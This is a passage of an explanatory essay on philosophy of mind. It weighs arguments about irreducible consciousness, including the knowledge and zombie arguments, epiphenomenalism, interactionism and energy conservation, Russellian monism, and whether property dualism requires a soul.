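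The related *stage theory*, which the philosopher Harriet Baber recommends, accepts that persons exist but holds that each is an instantaneous stage, never identical with the stages that come after. On this view, a person survives by having the right kind of successor. The traveller therefore isn't identical with the man on Mars, but he wouldn't have been identical with any later man on Earth if he had stayed there either.

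Neither theory requires souls, but neither supports the claim that the teleporter is a special kind of death. If no one ever persists, you can't object that the teleporter, unlike sleep, stops you from persisting. You would have to say that a night's sleep is just as bad, or find some other difference that matters, such as the destruction of the brain.

Someone who denies the self can still argue that murder is worse than sleep, because murder ends a series of experiences that would otherwise have continued, perhaps happily, and leaves other people grieving. The series resumes after a night's sleep, as it does on Mars after the teleporter.

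## Can consciousness be irreducible and still make a difference to what we do?

Many people who don't believe in souls still doubt that a toothache is nothing more than nerve cells signalling to one another. They may think that the traveller who enters the teleporter is an animal or a stream of experience rather than a soul, but that his toothache has a painful quality that physics leaves out. Critics answer that the toothache then can't send him to the dentist, because physics already accounts for everything his body does. They could mean that these beliefs contradict one another, or only that the beliefs could all be true only by a very unlikely coincidence. A contradiction would refute the position, but people sometimes have good reason to accept a coincidence.

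### Mary and the zombies

The Australian philosopher Frank Jackson imagined a neuroscientist called Mary who knows everything physical there is to know about colour vision but has spent her whole life in a black-and-white room. When she finally leaves and sees something red, she seems to learn what it is like to see red. As Chalmers (2002) explains in *Consciousness and its Place in Nature*, the *knowledge argument* goes like this:

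1. Before she leaves the room, Mary knows all the physical facts.
2. She doesn't know all the facts, because she doesn't know what it is like to see red.
3. So some facts aren't physical.

Knut Nordby, a Norwegian biologist, was close to a real-life Mary. He studied the physiology of colour vision, although his own retinas had no cones, the cells that detect colour.

Some physicalists reply that Mary gains only a skill, such as the ability to recognise and imagine red. Others accept that she gains knowledge but say that she has learned an old fact in a new way. Similarly, if you know an entire railway timetable, you still learn something when you look at the clock and realise that your train is leaving *now*, even though the timetable already included that departure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the usual objection that the word "now" picks out a time without describing it,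 while Mary's experience seems to show her what red is like. Jackson later gave up the argument's conclusion and became a physicalist.

The *zombie argument* starts from a being that matches you atom for atom but has no experience at all. Nobody expects the machine on Mars to build one. The question is whether one could have existed, perhaps in a universe with different laws:

1. We can conceive of zombies without contradiction.
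2. If we can conceive of them in this way, they are possible.
3. If they are possible, consciousness is something over and above the physical.
4. So consciousness isn't physical.

Saul Kripke illustrated the third step by imagining God creating the world. If zombies are possible, then after putting every atom in place, God still had to do something more to make anyone conscious.

Most professional philosophers accept that zombies are conceivable, so the argument is mostly about whether they are possible. We can also conceive of water that isn't H₂O, but if water is H₂O, it couldn't have been anything else. Chalmers answers that someone who imagines water without H₂O is imagining a real possibility, in which some other clear liquid fills the lakes, and mistakenly calling that liquid water. He thinks we can't explain zombies away like this, because a state is pain exactly when it feels like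 pain.

Spackman calls the *phenomenal concepts strategy* perhaps the most widely accepted physicalist reply. It holds that we can think about a pain by feeling it or by studying the nervous system, and that no reasoning leads from one to the other. That would explain why we can conceive of the nerve activity without the pain even if they are the same thing. Chalmers objects that anyone who knew all of physics could work out that water is H₂O, but could not work out that pain is nerve activity and would have to accept the identity as basic. Elsewhere in science, he says, basic connections of this kind are laws, and laws connect different things.

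Neither argument is a proof, because a physicalist can accept a basic identity without contradicting herself. But both are serious reasons to think consciousness is irreducible, and neither involves a soul.

### Four claims and a hot tap

Suppose you hold your hand under a tap while the water heats up. After a few seconds it hurts, and you pull your hand away. (A sudden burn would be a worse example, because a reflex through the spinal cord can move your hand before you feel anything.) Each of these claims has some appeal:

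1. Conscious states, such as your pain, aren't physical.
2. Conscious states cause behaviour, as when the pain makes you pull your hand away.
3. Every physical event that has a cause has a sufficient physical cause, meaning one that needs no help from anything non-physical. This is the principle of causal closure.
4. Behaviour doesn't regularly have two separate sufficient causes.

They can't all be true. If closure holds, the movement of your hand has a sufficient physical cause, presumably some neurons firing in your brain. The pain also causes the movement, and if the pain isn't physical, it isn't the firing of those neurons. So the movement has two causes, and so does everything else anyone does because of a feeling.

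You can escape the contradiction by giving up any one of the four:

- *Physicalism* gives up the claim that the pain isn't physical. The pain is the firing of the neurons, or nothing over and above it, so your hand has only one cause to obey.
- *Epiphenomenalism* gives up the claim that the pain causes the movement. The neurons cause both, and the pain has no physical effects.
- *Interactionism* gives up closure. The pain changes what happens in your brain, and the physical events alone would not have been enough to move your hand.
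- *Overdetermination* gives up the claim about separate causes. The neurons are enough to move your hand, and so is the pain.

The same test applies if we replace the pain with an immaterial soul's decision. A soul that moves your hand also conflicts with closure, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that an epiphenomenalist can take experiences to be properties of the body or of a non-physical mind. So someone who thinks consciousness is irreducible faces the same problem whether or not she believes in souls. Either way, she has three consistent options and has to weigh their drawbacks.

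E. J. Lowe suggested a more modest solution. The neurons do bring about the movement that physics would lead us to expect, but only by causing the pain, which occurs at the same moment and moves your hand. Scientists would never notice the pain's role, because they would see the right neurons firing and then the right movement. This keeps a weakened form of closure, on which the physical cause is always sufficient but sometimes works through something non-physical.

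Lowe's critics object that it would then be a coincidence that every pain has the effect its physical cause could have had without it. Lowe doubted that it makes sense to call a basic law of nature a coincidence. But even if he is right, his theory adds a step to the causal story without explaining anything more, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains. Scientists normally prefer the simpler of two theories that explain the same things, and the simpler theory here is epiphenomenalism. That counts against Lowe's proposal but doesn't show that it is contradictory.

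### Two causes for one movement

Sometimes an event has two sufficient causes. Two snipers might fire at the same man, with both bullets reaching his heart at the same instant. Such cases are rare, but on the overdetermination view something like this happens whenever a feeling makes you act.

The objection is that if the neurons already determine everything about how your hand moves, the pain has nothing left to contribute. Eugene Mills, who defends overdetermination, replies that a rock can be enough to break a window, but if the break is the third in the house that year, the rock isn't responsible for its being the third. So a sufficient cause of an event needn't explain all of the event's features.

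That is true, but being the third breakage of the year depends on what happened to the other windows. The pain is supposed to affect the movement itself, including when it starts and how fast it goes, and under closure the neurons already determine all of that. Mills's view is consistent, and a law of nature that always joins the pain to the firing would make the double cause less of a coincidence than the two bullets. The double cause still seems wasteful, because the neurons alone were enough to move your hand.

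### Does the same test catch some physicalists?

*Non-reductive physicalists* accept that every particular pain is a physical event, or at least that the physical facts guarantee it. But they deny that being in pain is the same property as having certain human neurons fire, since an octopus might feel pain with a nervous system very unlike ours.

Jaegwon Kim argued that these physicalists have the same trouble as dualists. Even if your pain and the firing of your neurons are a single event, we can ask which of its properties moved your hand. When a soprano's high note shatters a glass, the pitch and the loudness matter, but the meaning of the word she is singing doesn't. Kim's *exclusion argument* runs roughly as follows:

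1. Being in pain isn't the same property as having these neurons fire.
2. Having these neurons fire is enough to move your hand.
3. If one property is enough to produce an effect, a different property doesn't also produce it, unless the effect has two separate causes.
4. The movement of your hand doesn't have two separate causes.
5. So your being in pain doesn't move your hand.

The best-known reply comes from Stephen Yablo, who imagined a pigeon called Sophie, trained to peck at red things. She pecks at a scarlet triangle. Its being scarlet is enough to make her peck, but nobody would conclude that its being red was irrelevant. Scarlet is a way of being red, so both properties can make a difference. Red may even be the better explanation, since she would also have pecked at a crimson triangle. Similarly, having these neurons fire may be one way of being in pain, and your hand would still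 have moved if you had been in pain through slightly different neurons firing.

If this is right, the third step of Kim's argument is false, and non-reductive physicalism is consistent. But a dualist can't simply borrow the reply. It works only if the physical facts guarantee the pain, as being scarlet guarantees being red, and a dualist who accepts the zombie argument thinks that the same neurons could have fired without any pain.

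Kim himself ended up close to dualism. In his 2005 book *Physicalism, or Something Near Enough*, he argued that we can reduce beliefs and desires to what they do, but we can't reduce how experiences feel in this way. He concluded that these feelings have no effects of their own.

### Would a non-physical cause break the laws of physics?

People often say that interactionism is impossible because nothing immaterial could push a neuron. Chalmers replies that Newton never found a mechanism by which gravity pulls, either. At some point physics simply states a law, and an interactionist can do the same for minds and brains. (The pairing problem, about why a soul moves one body and not another, is a separate worry.)

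Another objection, which goes back to Leibniz, appeals to the conservation of energy. Cucu and Pitts (2019), in *How Dualists Should (Not) Respond to the Objection from Energy Conservation*, put it in roughly this form:

1. If non-physical minds influenced brains, energy conservation would fail in brains.
2. Energy conservation doesn't fail in brains.
3. So non-physical minds don't influence brains.

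Conservation doesn't mean that the amount of energy in your brain never changes, since blood brings energy in and heat carries it away. It means that the energy in any region changes only by flowing across the region's boundary. If nobody is born or dies in a room, the number of people in it changes only when somebody goes through a door. In one dimension, physicists write this as

∂ρ/∂t + ∂j/∂x = 0

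where ρ is the density of energy at a place and j is the flow of energy past it.

Lowe once suggested that a mind could act without adding any energy, by slightly changing a physical constant inside the brain, such as the charge of the electron. Cucu and Pitts test this with a very simple physical field, φ, whose behaviour depends on a constant, k. If a mind can vary k, the equation becomes

∂ρ/∂t + ∂j/∂x = ½φ² ∂k/∂t

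The right-hand side is zero when k stays the same, so energy is conserved, but it is generally not zero when the mind changes k, so energy appears or disappears at that place.

This is an instance of a theorem that Emmy Noether published in 1918. Energy is conserved if and only if the laws are the same at every moment. If a mind acts on a brain at some moments and not at others, the laws are not the same at every moment, so conservation must fail there. Conservation also applies to each place separately, so it would still fail if, as the philosopher C. J. Ducasse supposed, the missing energy appeared somewhere else at once. Nor does it help to say that the mind has its own energy. Cucu and Pitts object by asking what rate of change in a belief would offset the kinetic energy of a one-gram mass moving at two metres per second.

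So they accept the first step of the objection but reject the second because it begs the question. In physics, conservation holds wherever the laws are uniform, and they won't be uniform in brains if minds act there. The rest of physics would be safe, since conservation would still hold wherever no minds are at work. Leonhard Euler, who first formulated local conservation laws, firmly believed that mind and body interact.

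Collins, in *Modern Physics and the Energy Conservation Objection to Mind-Body Dualism*, also thinks the objection fails, but for a different reason. He argues that energy conservation doesn't have the role in current physics that the objection requires, and that it is already in doubt in general relativity. Cucu and Pitts reply that general relativity does have conservation laws, though physicists find them hard to interpret, and that the theory makes it harder, not easier, for souls to act on bodies.

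Cucu and Pitts seem right that the conservation laws don't refute interactionism, let alone make it contradictory. But their defence turns the dispute into a question about brains, because if minds do move matter, there should be places in the brain where physical causes don't fully account for what happens.

David Papineau argues that by the 1950s and 1960s there was clear evidence that physical causes are enough to explain physical effects, even in living bodies, and that this is why so many philosophers became materialists then. Biologists had once expected to find special forces in living things, but cells turned out to run on ordinary chemistry. In 1952 Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published equations that describe the nerve impulse in a squid as a movement of charged particles across a membrane, without any contribution from a mind. But Alin Cucu argued in 2023 that some critical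 events in neurons still have no sufficient physical explanation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this claim needs further investigation.

Even if Cucu is right, an event that nobody can yet explain may still have an ordinary physical cause. To make a strong case for interaction, somebody would have to measure the physical influences on a neuron and show that they don't fully explain what it does. Closure hasn't been directly confirmed either, since nobody has tracked every influence on the neurons involved in a human decision, and the effects of a mind might be too small to detect. The evidence still favours closure, because a century of research inside cells has found many chemical processes and no well-established exception, but a new experiment could change that.

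Quantum mechanics may make interactionism easier to defend. On the standard formulation, a particle can be in a blend of two positions until somebody measures it, and then it settles into one. Physicists don't agree on what counts as a measurement, so Chalmers thinks we should take seriously the idea that conscious observation makes the particle settle. Other interpretations give consciousness no such role. It is also unclear how consciousness could control the result. Quantum mechanics gives each result a fixed probability. If your pain reliably tipped the results towards pulling your hand away, their frequencies would no longer match those probabilities. If it didn't tip them, it is hard to see how the pain would be much use to you.

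### Pain without effects

Someone who accepts closure and also thinks that pain isn't physical may conclude that pain has no effects. The biologist Thomas Huxley popularised this view in the nineteenth century, partly because of reflexes he had seen in frogs.

The view that pain doesn't cause movement is hard to believe, but no observation contradicts it. We observe only that the pain comes before the movement. A falling barometer also comes before a storm, but it doesn't cause the storm; low pressure causes both. Chalmers says that if your neurons cause both the pain and the movement, everything will seem to you just as it does now.

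William James asked why consciousness would have evolved if it did nothing. Jackson answered that evolution produces plenty of useless by-products. A polar bear's coat evolved because it is warm, and its weight is a by-product that doesn't help the bear. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that a thick coat has to be heavy, but physical laws don't explain why the brain states that move your hand also hurt. The epiphenomenalist needs extra laws of nature to link brain states to feelings.

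Chalmers accepts such laws and points out that they ensure evolution will produce feelings whenever it produces the right brains. But James also noticed that harmful things mostly hurt and beneficial things mostly feel good. If feelings had no effects, burns might have felt pleasant and we would still have pulled our hands away. Epiphenomenalism doesn't explain why the linking laws happen to give us feelings that suit our behaviour.

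Epiphenomenalism also weakens our reasons for thinking that other people are conscious. When your neighbour burns her hand and swears, you suppose that pain is making her swear. An epiphenomenalist can't say that, because he thinks her neurons fully explain the swearing. He has to assume that the laws linking brain states to experience are the same for her as for him. That assumption seems reasonable, and he would need it for the replica on Mars too, but he has lost the most obvious evidence for it.

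### Why do we talk about consciousness?

Epiphenomenalism is hardest to believe when you consider why anyone says that they are conscious. You take your hand out of the hot water and say "That hurt." Your lips and tongue are physical, so if closure holds, their movements have a sufficient physical cause. According to the epiphenomenalist, your pain is no part of that cause. Your zombie twin would say the same words for the same reasons. Chalmers's zombie twin would write the same books arguing that physics can't explain his experiences, although he would have none. Chalmers calls this the *paradox of phenomenal judgement* and discusses it in *The Conscious Mind* (1996).

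Yudkowsky (2008), in *Zombies! Zombies?*, thinks the paradox makes epiphenomenalism untenable. On that view, he says, Chalmers has an inner part that has experiences and an outer part that types. The outer part works entirely by physics, unaffected by consciousness. It still draws elaborate conclusions about consciousness, so Yudkowsky says it must be deranged. Yet according to the epiphenomenalist these conclusions are correct, which Yudkowsky calls "a separate and additional miracle".

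Yudkowsky compares epiphenomenalism with two rival theories. Physicalists and substance dualists both think that consciousness makes us talk about it, but physicalists place it in the brain and substance dualists place it outside physics. The epiphenomenalist has to suppose that consciousness exists, that something else makes us talk about it, and that what we say is true anyway. Each extra assumption can only lower the probability of the whole, so he concludes that both rivals are more likely.

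Yudkowsky's objection is that epiphenomenalism requires an implausible coincidence. Richard Chappell, a philosopher who favours epiphenomenalism, pointed out in the comments that Yudkowsky had shown the zombie world to be strange but hadn't found a contradiction in it. He also argued that the match between our words and our experiences isn't a miracle, because a law of nature guarantees it. The constants of physics could also have had values that ruled out life, but most atheists don't regard the actual values as a miracle.

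But a law that guarantees the match doesn't remove the coincidence, because we can still ask why the laws produce this match. Other laws could have given us the same brains and conversations but different experiences. People would then say "That hurt" after a moment of bliss. Chalmers admits that we seem lucky not to live in such a world. He suggests that the matching laws might be the most natural ones, but accepts that the epiphenomenalist has to show this.

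A different argument threatens to make epiphenomenalism defeat itself:

1. You can know about something only if it helps to cause your belief about it.
2. If epiphenomenalism is true, your experiences cause none of your beliefs.
3. So if epiphenomenalism is true, you don't know that you have experiences.

If this argument worked, it would raise a much worse problem for epiphenomenalists than a coincidence. They start from the fact that they know they are conscious, and their theory would imply that they don't know it.

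Chalmers rejects the first step. In a passage from his book that Yudkowsky quotes, he says that "it is *having* the experiences that justifies the beliefs". He thinks a red experience is part of the belief that you are having one, so nothing has to carry information from the experience to the belief. Your zombie twin makes the same noises but has no such experience, so he doesn't have the same belief. Chalmers grants that his brain may not be justified in believing he is conscious, but says he himself is justified, because there is more to him than his brain.

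This reply seems to answer the charge of self-defeat. We often need a causal link to know about distant things, such as the weather in Rio, but it isn't obvious that we need one to know that we are in pain. The reply does much less to explain the coincidence, because even if Chalmers is justified in his belief, the processes that produced the sentences in his book would have produced them whether or not he had ever felt anything.

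Yudkowsky's argument also doesn't refute the zombie argument. Chalmers replied that he thinks zombies are possible but doesn't prefer epiphenomenalism to the other non-physicalist views. An interactionist can also accept that zombies are possible. She thinks your pain helps to move your hand, but she can imagine a world in which your hand moves the same way and something without feeling plays the pain's causal role, or nothing does.

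According to interactionism, pain is one of the causes of our saying "That hurt". But Chalmers has argued that interactionism doesn't wholly escape the paradox. Suppose we discovered a non-physical mind and learned exactly which neurons it affects and when. We could then imagine something that affects the same neurons at the same times but feels nothing, so the feeling again seems to add nothing to the explanation of what we say. The interactionist can insist that in our world the feeling itself affects the neurons. A physicist could give the same answer about matter, and the remaining view proposes roughly this.

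### What physics doesn't describe

In *The Analysis of Matter*, Bertrand Russell observed that physics describes only how things are related to one another and what they do. Mass, for example, is whatever makes a thing resist acceleration, and physics doesn't describe what that is in itself. *Russellian monism* is the view that this hidden nature of matter is consciousness, or something simpler from which consciousness arises.

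If that is right, physics describes the pattern of activity in the neurons that move your hand, and your pain comes from the nature of whatever has that pattern. The pain isn't an addition to the neurons, so the movement has one cause and no energy appears from nowhere.

This view gives up a different one of the four claims depending on what we mean by "physical". If the word covers the hidden nature of matter, your pain is physical. If it covers only what physics describes, your pain isn't physical and closure is false, but harmlessly so, because a pattern can't move anything unless something has that pattern. Chalmers says the view arguably fits the letter of materialism while sharing the spirit of its opponents.

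A Russellian monist can therefore tell Yudkowsky that consciousness, or whatever it arises from, helps cause philosophers to write about consciousness. A zombie would share only your structure, not what that structure is made of.

But the coincidence comes back in a milder form. If your chess set is wooden, a piece of wood really is blocking your rook, but the explanation of the game would be the same if the piece were ivory. Similarly, the structure of your brain seems to explain why you say "That hurt", and a different hidden nature with the same structure would have produced the same words. Chalmers accepts that this kind of explanatory irrelevance remains. A monist could avoid it by claiming that no other hidden nature is possible, but that claim needs its own argument.

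Russellian monism also faces the *combination problem*, which the other views don't. If consciousness belongs to the basic ingredients of matter, your brain contains an enormous number of tiny experiences, or things not quite like experiences. But when you held your hand under the tap, there seemed to be one pain and one person who had it. Nobody has explained how the tiny ingredients could add up to that. Chalmers considers avoiding this problem a significant advantage of interactionism.

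## Does irreducible consciousness require a soul?

When your hand hurt under the tap, somebody had the pain. Property dualists think that whoever has a pain can be an ordinary animal, even if the pain isn't physical. Several philosophers reply that anyone who accepts non-physical pains must also accept a non-physical thing that has them. If they are right, believing that consciousness is irreducible commits you to believing in something like a soul.

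### Existing alone and lasting

Much of the confusion here comes from two senses of "substance". Descartes meant something that "can exist all by itself". A desk's size is not a substance in this sense, because it depends on the desk's shape and other properties. Lowe (2012) means a persisting object that can change some of its properties, as a tomato does when it ripens.

If a single flash of pain could occur in an otherwise empty universe, it could exist by itself, but it wouldn't last. A shadow can last all afternoon, changing shape as it crosses a lawn, but it can't exist without something to cast it.

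The traveller who wants to wake up on Mars needs something that lasts. Learning that his present headache could have existed without a body wouldn't help him if nothing that has the headache will exist tomorrow. So it matters which kind of substance each argument supports.

### Which lump of matter has the pain?

In 2010 Dean Zimmerman published an argument that starts from the vague boundaries of brains and bodies. Suppose an oxygen molecule is halfway through the wall of a blood vessel in your head. Nothing settles whether it is part of your brain yet. There are countless slightly different lumps of matter in your skull, and each has as good a claim as the others to be your brain. With this in mind, the argument goes roughly as follows:

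1. If your pain isn't physical but you are, then some physical object has the pain.
2. The obvious candidates, such as your brain and your body, have vague boundaries.
3. Their boundaries are vague because nobody has decided exactly which particles words like "brain" cover.
4. It is implausible that a basic feature of the world belongs to an object whose limits depend on how we talk.
5. So if a physical object has the pain, it is a precisely bounded object that nobody has discovered.
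6. Believing in such an object isn't clearly more reasonable than believing that something non-physical has the pain.

This is less of a problem for physicalists, because they can treat pain like the weight of a cloud. Once you know about all the droplets, it doesn't matter much which of them you count as part of the cloud. But a property dualist thinks that a law of nature adds the pain to the physical facts, and it seems the law must add it to something in particular.

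She can answer that the law might simply produce a pain whenever neurons fire in a certain way. We then attribute the pain to the person whose neurons fired, so no law has to specify which of the overlapping lumps has it. Dualists who think that brains generate souls, a view Zimmerman takes seriously, need a similar answer, because the stray molecule also makes it unclear which lump generates the soul.

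Goff (2014) uses vagueness to reach a very different conclusion. If some large objects are conscious and others aren't, he argues, the laws that produce consciousness must be so precise that a slight change to one particle could switch it on or off. He finds this deeply implausible and concludes that property dualists should say *all* large objects are conscious. Most people would sooner accept the precise threshold than believe that tables are conscious. But his argument shows that a property dualist can take vagueness seriously without accepting souls.

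### Can a brain have non-physical properties?

Schneider (2009), in *Why Property Dualists Must Reject Physicalism About Substance*, argues from what it is to be a thing at all. On the *bundle theory*, a thing is just its properties, held together by a relation that Bertrand Russell called compresence. A tomato is then a bundle of redness, roundness and so on. On the *substratum theory*, there is also an underlying something that has the properties. Her argument runs roughly like this:

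1. A thing is either a bundle of properties or a bundle together with a substratum.
2. If it is a bundle, whether it is physical depends on the properties in it.
3. If it also has a substratum, the answer is the same, because a bare substratum has no character of its own to make it physical.
4. If property dualism is true, your mind has properties that aren't physical.
5. So your mind isn't a purely physical thing.

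Schneider allows that the mind might be a hybrid, a bundle of both physical and non-physical properties, but she says that a hybrid isn't purely physical either.

A property dualist can accept this without giving up much, because she already holds that brains have some non-physical properties. If a "purely physical" thing is one without any such properties, the conclusion only repeats her view. The hybrid is still the brain, a bodily organ that can't leave the skull and travel to Mars by itself.

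She can also reject the choice between the two theories. Perhaps a property isn't part of the thing that has it, just as a club isn't part of its members. If so, a brain can have a pain without containing a non-physical ingredient.

Or she might say that experiences are passing features of the brain and don't determine what kind of thing it is. Schneider finds it odd for a property dualist, who thinks that experiences are among the basic features of the universe, to give them so minor a role. Schneider writes that they would have "lofty credentials, but no office". But an electron's position is about as basic as anything in physics, and it doesn't determine what kind of thing the electron is.

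Schneider's other argument doesn't depend on any theory of things. It uses the possibility of zombies:

1. Your brain could have existed without consciousness.
2. A mind couldn't exist without consciousness.
3. So your mind isn't your brain.

But the claim about minds is ambiguous. Nobody can be a widow without having been married, but if Ann is a widow, it doesn't follow that Ann had to marry, or that Ann and the widow are two people. Similarly, perhaps we wouldn't call anything a mind unless it was conscious, and what we call your mind is your brain, which is conscious but might not have been. Schneider's conclusion requires the further premise that the thing that is your mind couldn't have existed without consciousness. A property dualist who thinks that we are animals will deny this, since she thinks we were once embryos that weren't conscious.

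Schneider also borrows a comparison from the philosopher Alvin Plantinga, who said that a physical thing can no more have thoughts than the number seven can weigh five pounds. She thinks property dualists should say the same about a physical thing having experiences. But numbers can't weigh anything because weight belongs to things that have a location and can press on other things, and nobody has given a comparable reason why a brain can't be in pain. You could study every neuron without finding the pain, which may show that the pain isn't a physical property, but not that it belongs to something other than the brain.

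Schneider's mental substance is also very modest. She suggests that it could be a bundle of experiences located where the brain is, and that the laws of nature could guarantee one for every suitable brain. She adds that, on the bundle theory, accepting such substances commits property dualists to little more, because the substances are made of properties they already accept. If she is right, the replica on Mars also has a mind of this sort, but nothing in her account suggests that that mind came from Earth.

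### A world of ghosts

A stronger argument comes from Weir (2024), in *Property Dualism Implies Substance Dualism*, who had also defended it in work from 2021 and 2023. He turns the zombie argument around. Instead of a world with all our matter and no experience, he asks us to conceive of a *ghost world*, with all our experiences and no matter:

1. You can't prove that anything physical exists by reasoning from facts about experience alone.
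2. If you can't prove it in this way, then experience could exist without anything physical.
3. If experience could exist without anything physical, then some non-physical thing could exist by itself.
4. So there is a non-physical substance, in Descartes' sense.

In support of the opening claim, Weir points out that if it were false, we could refute George Berkeley, who thought that only minds and their ideas exist, just by thinking carefully about a headache. Nobody has found a refutation like this that most philosophers accept. Chalmers, the best-known property dualist, agrees that facts about experience don't logically guarantee an external world.

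The next step uses the principle that property dualists rely on when they argue that zombies are possible. They think we grasp what pain is by feeling it, so it has no hidden nature that could tie it to matter. Weir says they can't use this principle to argue that matter could exist without experience and then reject it when someone argues that experience could exist without matter.

Even so, an experience may need something else in order to exist. A note's pitch can't exist without some loudness, and perhaps a pain can't exist without somebody who feels it. Weir answers that whatever else the experience needs must also be non-physical, since experience doesn't require anything physical. The pain and its subject could then exist together without anything else.

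Property dualists have usually rejected older versions of this argument. Descartes argued that *I* could exist without a body. Chalmers objects that "I" might refer to something essentially embodied, even if reasoning alone can't reveal this. Weir avoids the problem by leaving out "I" and talking only about experiences.

Another objection, which is harder to avoid, is that the ghost world shows at most that a type of pain doesn't need a brain, while Weir's conclusion is about tokens, or particular pains. A ghost might have a pain exactly like yours, but it doesn't follow that *your* pain could have existed without your brain. Similarly, another car could have a dent exactly like the one in yours, but your car's dent couldn't exist without your car. Saul Kripke argued that a particular pain could exist without any physical event, but Chalmers replied that we are bad at judging what would count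 as "that very thing" in other possible worlds.

Weir says that property dualists can't make this objection, because physicalists could answer the zombie argument the same way, by saying that a brain exactly like yours could perhaps exist without consciousness but *your* brain couldn't. The two cases seem different, though. The zombie argument only has to show that the physical facts don't guarantee consciousness, and they don't if a physical duplicate of our world could lack it, whether or not that duplicate contains your very brain.

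Weir can still ask why your pain couldn't exist without your brain. A dent can't exist without the metal because it is just a shape the metal has, but a pain that isn't physical isn't the shape of anything. A property dualist has to say that your pain depends on your brain simply because it is your brain's pain. This is consistent, but it adds an unexplained connection to a theory that already has several.

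Russellian monists also have a reply. If the hidden nature of matter is consciousness, a world with all our experiences might contain matter after all, under another description. Weir accepts this reply but counts it as panpsychism rather than property dualism.

Even if Weir's argument works, it would show that some non-physical thing *could* exist alone, not that any ever does. The laws of nature might still tie every actual experience to a brain. The argument also would not show that the thing lasts. Weir quotes Hume's remark that perceptions can exist separately and "are, therefore, substances". A follower of Hume could accept the whole argument and conclude that each passing pain is a substance that belongs to no self. Weir thinks that an experience without a subject makes no sense, but that is a separate claim, and even a subject might exist for only a moment.

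### Lycan's scorecard

William Lycan is a materialist who takes dualism unusually seriously. Lycan, in *Giving Dualism its Due*, defended belief in souls against the usual objections, but he thought that property dualism must be easier to defend because it claims less. That is true if property dualism leaves it open whether there are souls. The probabilities then add up like this:

P(property dualism) = P(property dualism with souls) + P(property dualism without souls)

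So property dualism is at least as likely as the version of it with souls, though the version without souls can be less likely than that. If you thought the version with souls was 20 per cent likely and the version without them 10 per cent likely, you would think property dualism was 30 per cent likely, and if you learned that it was true, you should still think souls probably exist.

*Is property dualism better off than substance dualism?* (Lycan, 2012) therefore compares belief in souls with property dualism that rejects them. Lycan considers nine standard objections to souls and thinks five apply equally to non-physical properties. For example, if it is mysterious how a soul could move a neuron, it is just as mysterious how a non-physical pain could. The other four count slightly more against souls. One is that souls are extra things, which we don't seem to find when we look into our own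 minds. Another is that brain damage affects reasoning and emotion, when you might expect an immaterial mind to keep working. But Lycan points out that a soul might need a brain for complicated reasoning, just as most people need a calculator.

He then gives two objections that count only against property dualism without souls. The more serious one concerns *strong emergence*. Normally, a whole has its properties because of how its parts are arranged, as a wall is tall because its bricks are stacked high. But if a brain made entirely of physical parts has a non-physical pain, the arrangement of those parts doesn't account for the pain. An immaterial thing could have such a pain without this problem, because it isn't made of physical parts.

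The other objection is about how you know you are in pain. A soul could be directly aware of its own states, but Lycan thinks a physical brain seems the wrong sort of thing to be directly aware of a non-physical property. One reply is that your *belief* that you are in pain is a physical state of your brain, which the pain helps to cause.

Relying on strong emergence counts against a view, but positing a soul doesn't obviously avoid the problem. Babies don't have conscious experience before they have brains, so believers in souls usually have to say that a brain produces a soul, or that God provides one at the right time. Lycan admits that we may wonder where the soul comes from, but says that this doesn't strike us as impossible, as strong emergence does. Many people will have the opposite reaction, since producing a whole new thing seems at least as remarkable as giving an existing thing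 a new property.

Lycan writes in his abstract that substance dualism is "no less plausible than property dualism". But he concludes that property dualism is "perhaps a little better off", though not by enough for its defenders to boast that at least they aren't Cartesians. Both statements compare the plausibility of two theories he rejects, and neither shows that one theory leads to the other.

### Chalmers changes his preference

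Chalmers did more than anyone to make property dualism respectable again in the 1990s. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he later explained that he meant the label to leave open whether non-physical substances exist, and he has since said that he prefers substance dualism to property dualism. Weir also credits him with suggesting that the serious alternatives to physicalism are forms of panpsychism and substance dualism.

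Chalmers has raised two considerations that point in this direction. The first is the objection from strong emergence, which Lycan credits him with making in conversation. The second comes from *The Combination Problem for Panpsychism*, where Chalmers says that experiences always have a subject and mentions an argument that conscious subjects exist determinately while collections of parts don't. We can sometimes choose whether to count pebbles in a heap as making up a further object, but whether somebody feels your toothache doesn't seem to be up to us. If that is right, whoever feels it can't just be a collection of cells.

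But Chalmers discusses this argument as an objection to panpsychism, not as a proof that there are souls, and he calls the claim about collections highly controversial. An animalist would reject that claim, at least for living things. So although Chalmers, one of property dualism's best-known defenders, came to prefer another view, this doesn't show that property dualism is inconsistent.

### Experiences without a self

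All these arguments reach a soul only by assuming that an experience needs something that has it. The Abhidharma Buddhists, who sorted events into mental and physical kinds, rejected this assumption long before anyone used the term "property dualism". According to their texts, what we mistake for a self is a bundle of very brief events called *dharmas*.

On this sort of account, when a monk has a toothache, there are physical events in his jaw and a painful feeling, perhaps followed by a wish for it to stop and then an intention to find a dentist. The feeling isn't a physical event, but there is no monk in addition to this series of events who feels it. "The monk has a toothache" is a convenient way of saying that the feeling belongs to this series and not to his neighbour's.

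A view like this allows a kind of survival, since a series of mental events could continue after death without a soul to carry it, much as one candle can light another without anything solid passing between them. According to the encyclopedia, Buddhist philosophers have often combined the bundle theory with belief in reincarnation and in existence without a body.

Lowe has argued that bundles like this are impossible:

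1. If a person is only a bundle of mental events, then we can say which event is which without mentioning the person.
2. We can't do this.
3. So a person isn't only a bundle of mental events.

Suppose you and I both have a headache at the same time, and the two feel exactly alike. It seems that there are two headaches only because one is yours and the other is mine. Christopher Peacocke suggested that we could tell them apart by their causes and effects. Lowe replied that those causes include facts about people, such as whether they were awake and paying attention.

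Spackman gives two answers to arguments of this kind. We could say that the headache belongs to a body. Or we could accept that we have to *think* of pains as belonging to people, but still doubt that there are any lasting subjects, since the way we have to think might be misleading. The encyclopedia adds that a headache's identity might depend on the bundle it belongs to, just as a particular chess move's identity depends on its game. That would also explain why we can't imagine a headache leaving its bundle and existing on its own.

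A bundle theorist still has to say what holds the bundle together. When you see a dog and hear it bark, you have a single experience of seeing and hearing. Many bundle theorists say that the two are *co-conscious*, and treat this relation as basic. That isn't very satisfying, but believers in souls don't do much better. If they say that the soul holds your experiences together, but can't say how, they are also relying on an unexplained relation. And if a soul is nothing but consciousness, it is hard to say what happens to it when you are unconscious. Descartes thought we are always conscious, even when we don't seem to be. Swinburne thinks we exist intermittently and are still the same people after each gap.

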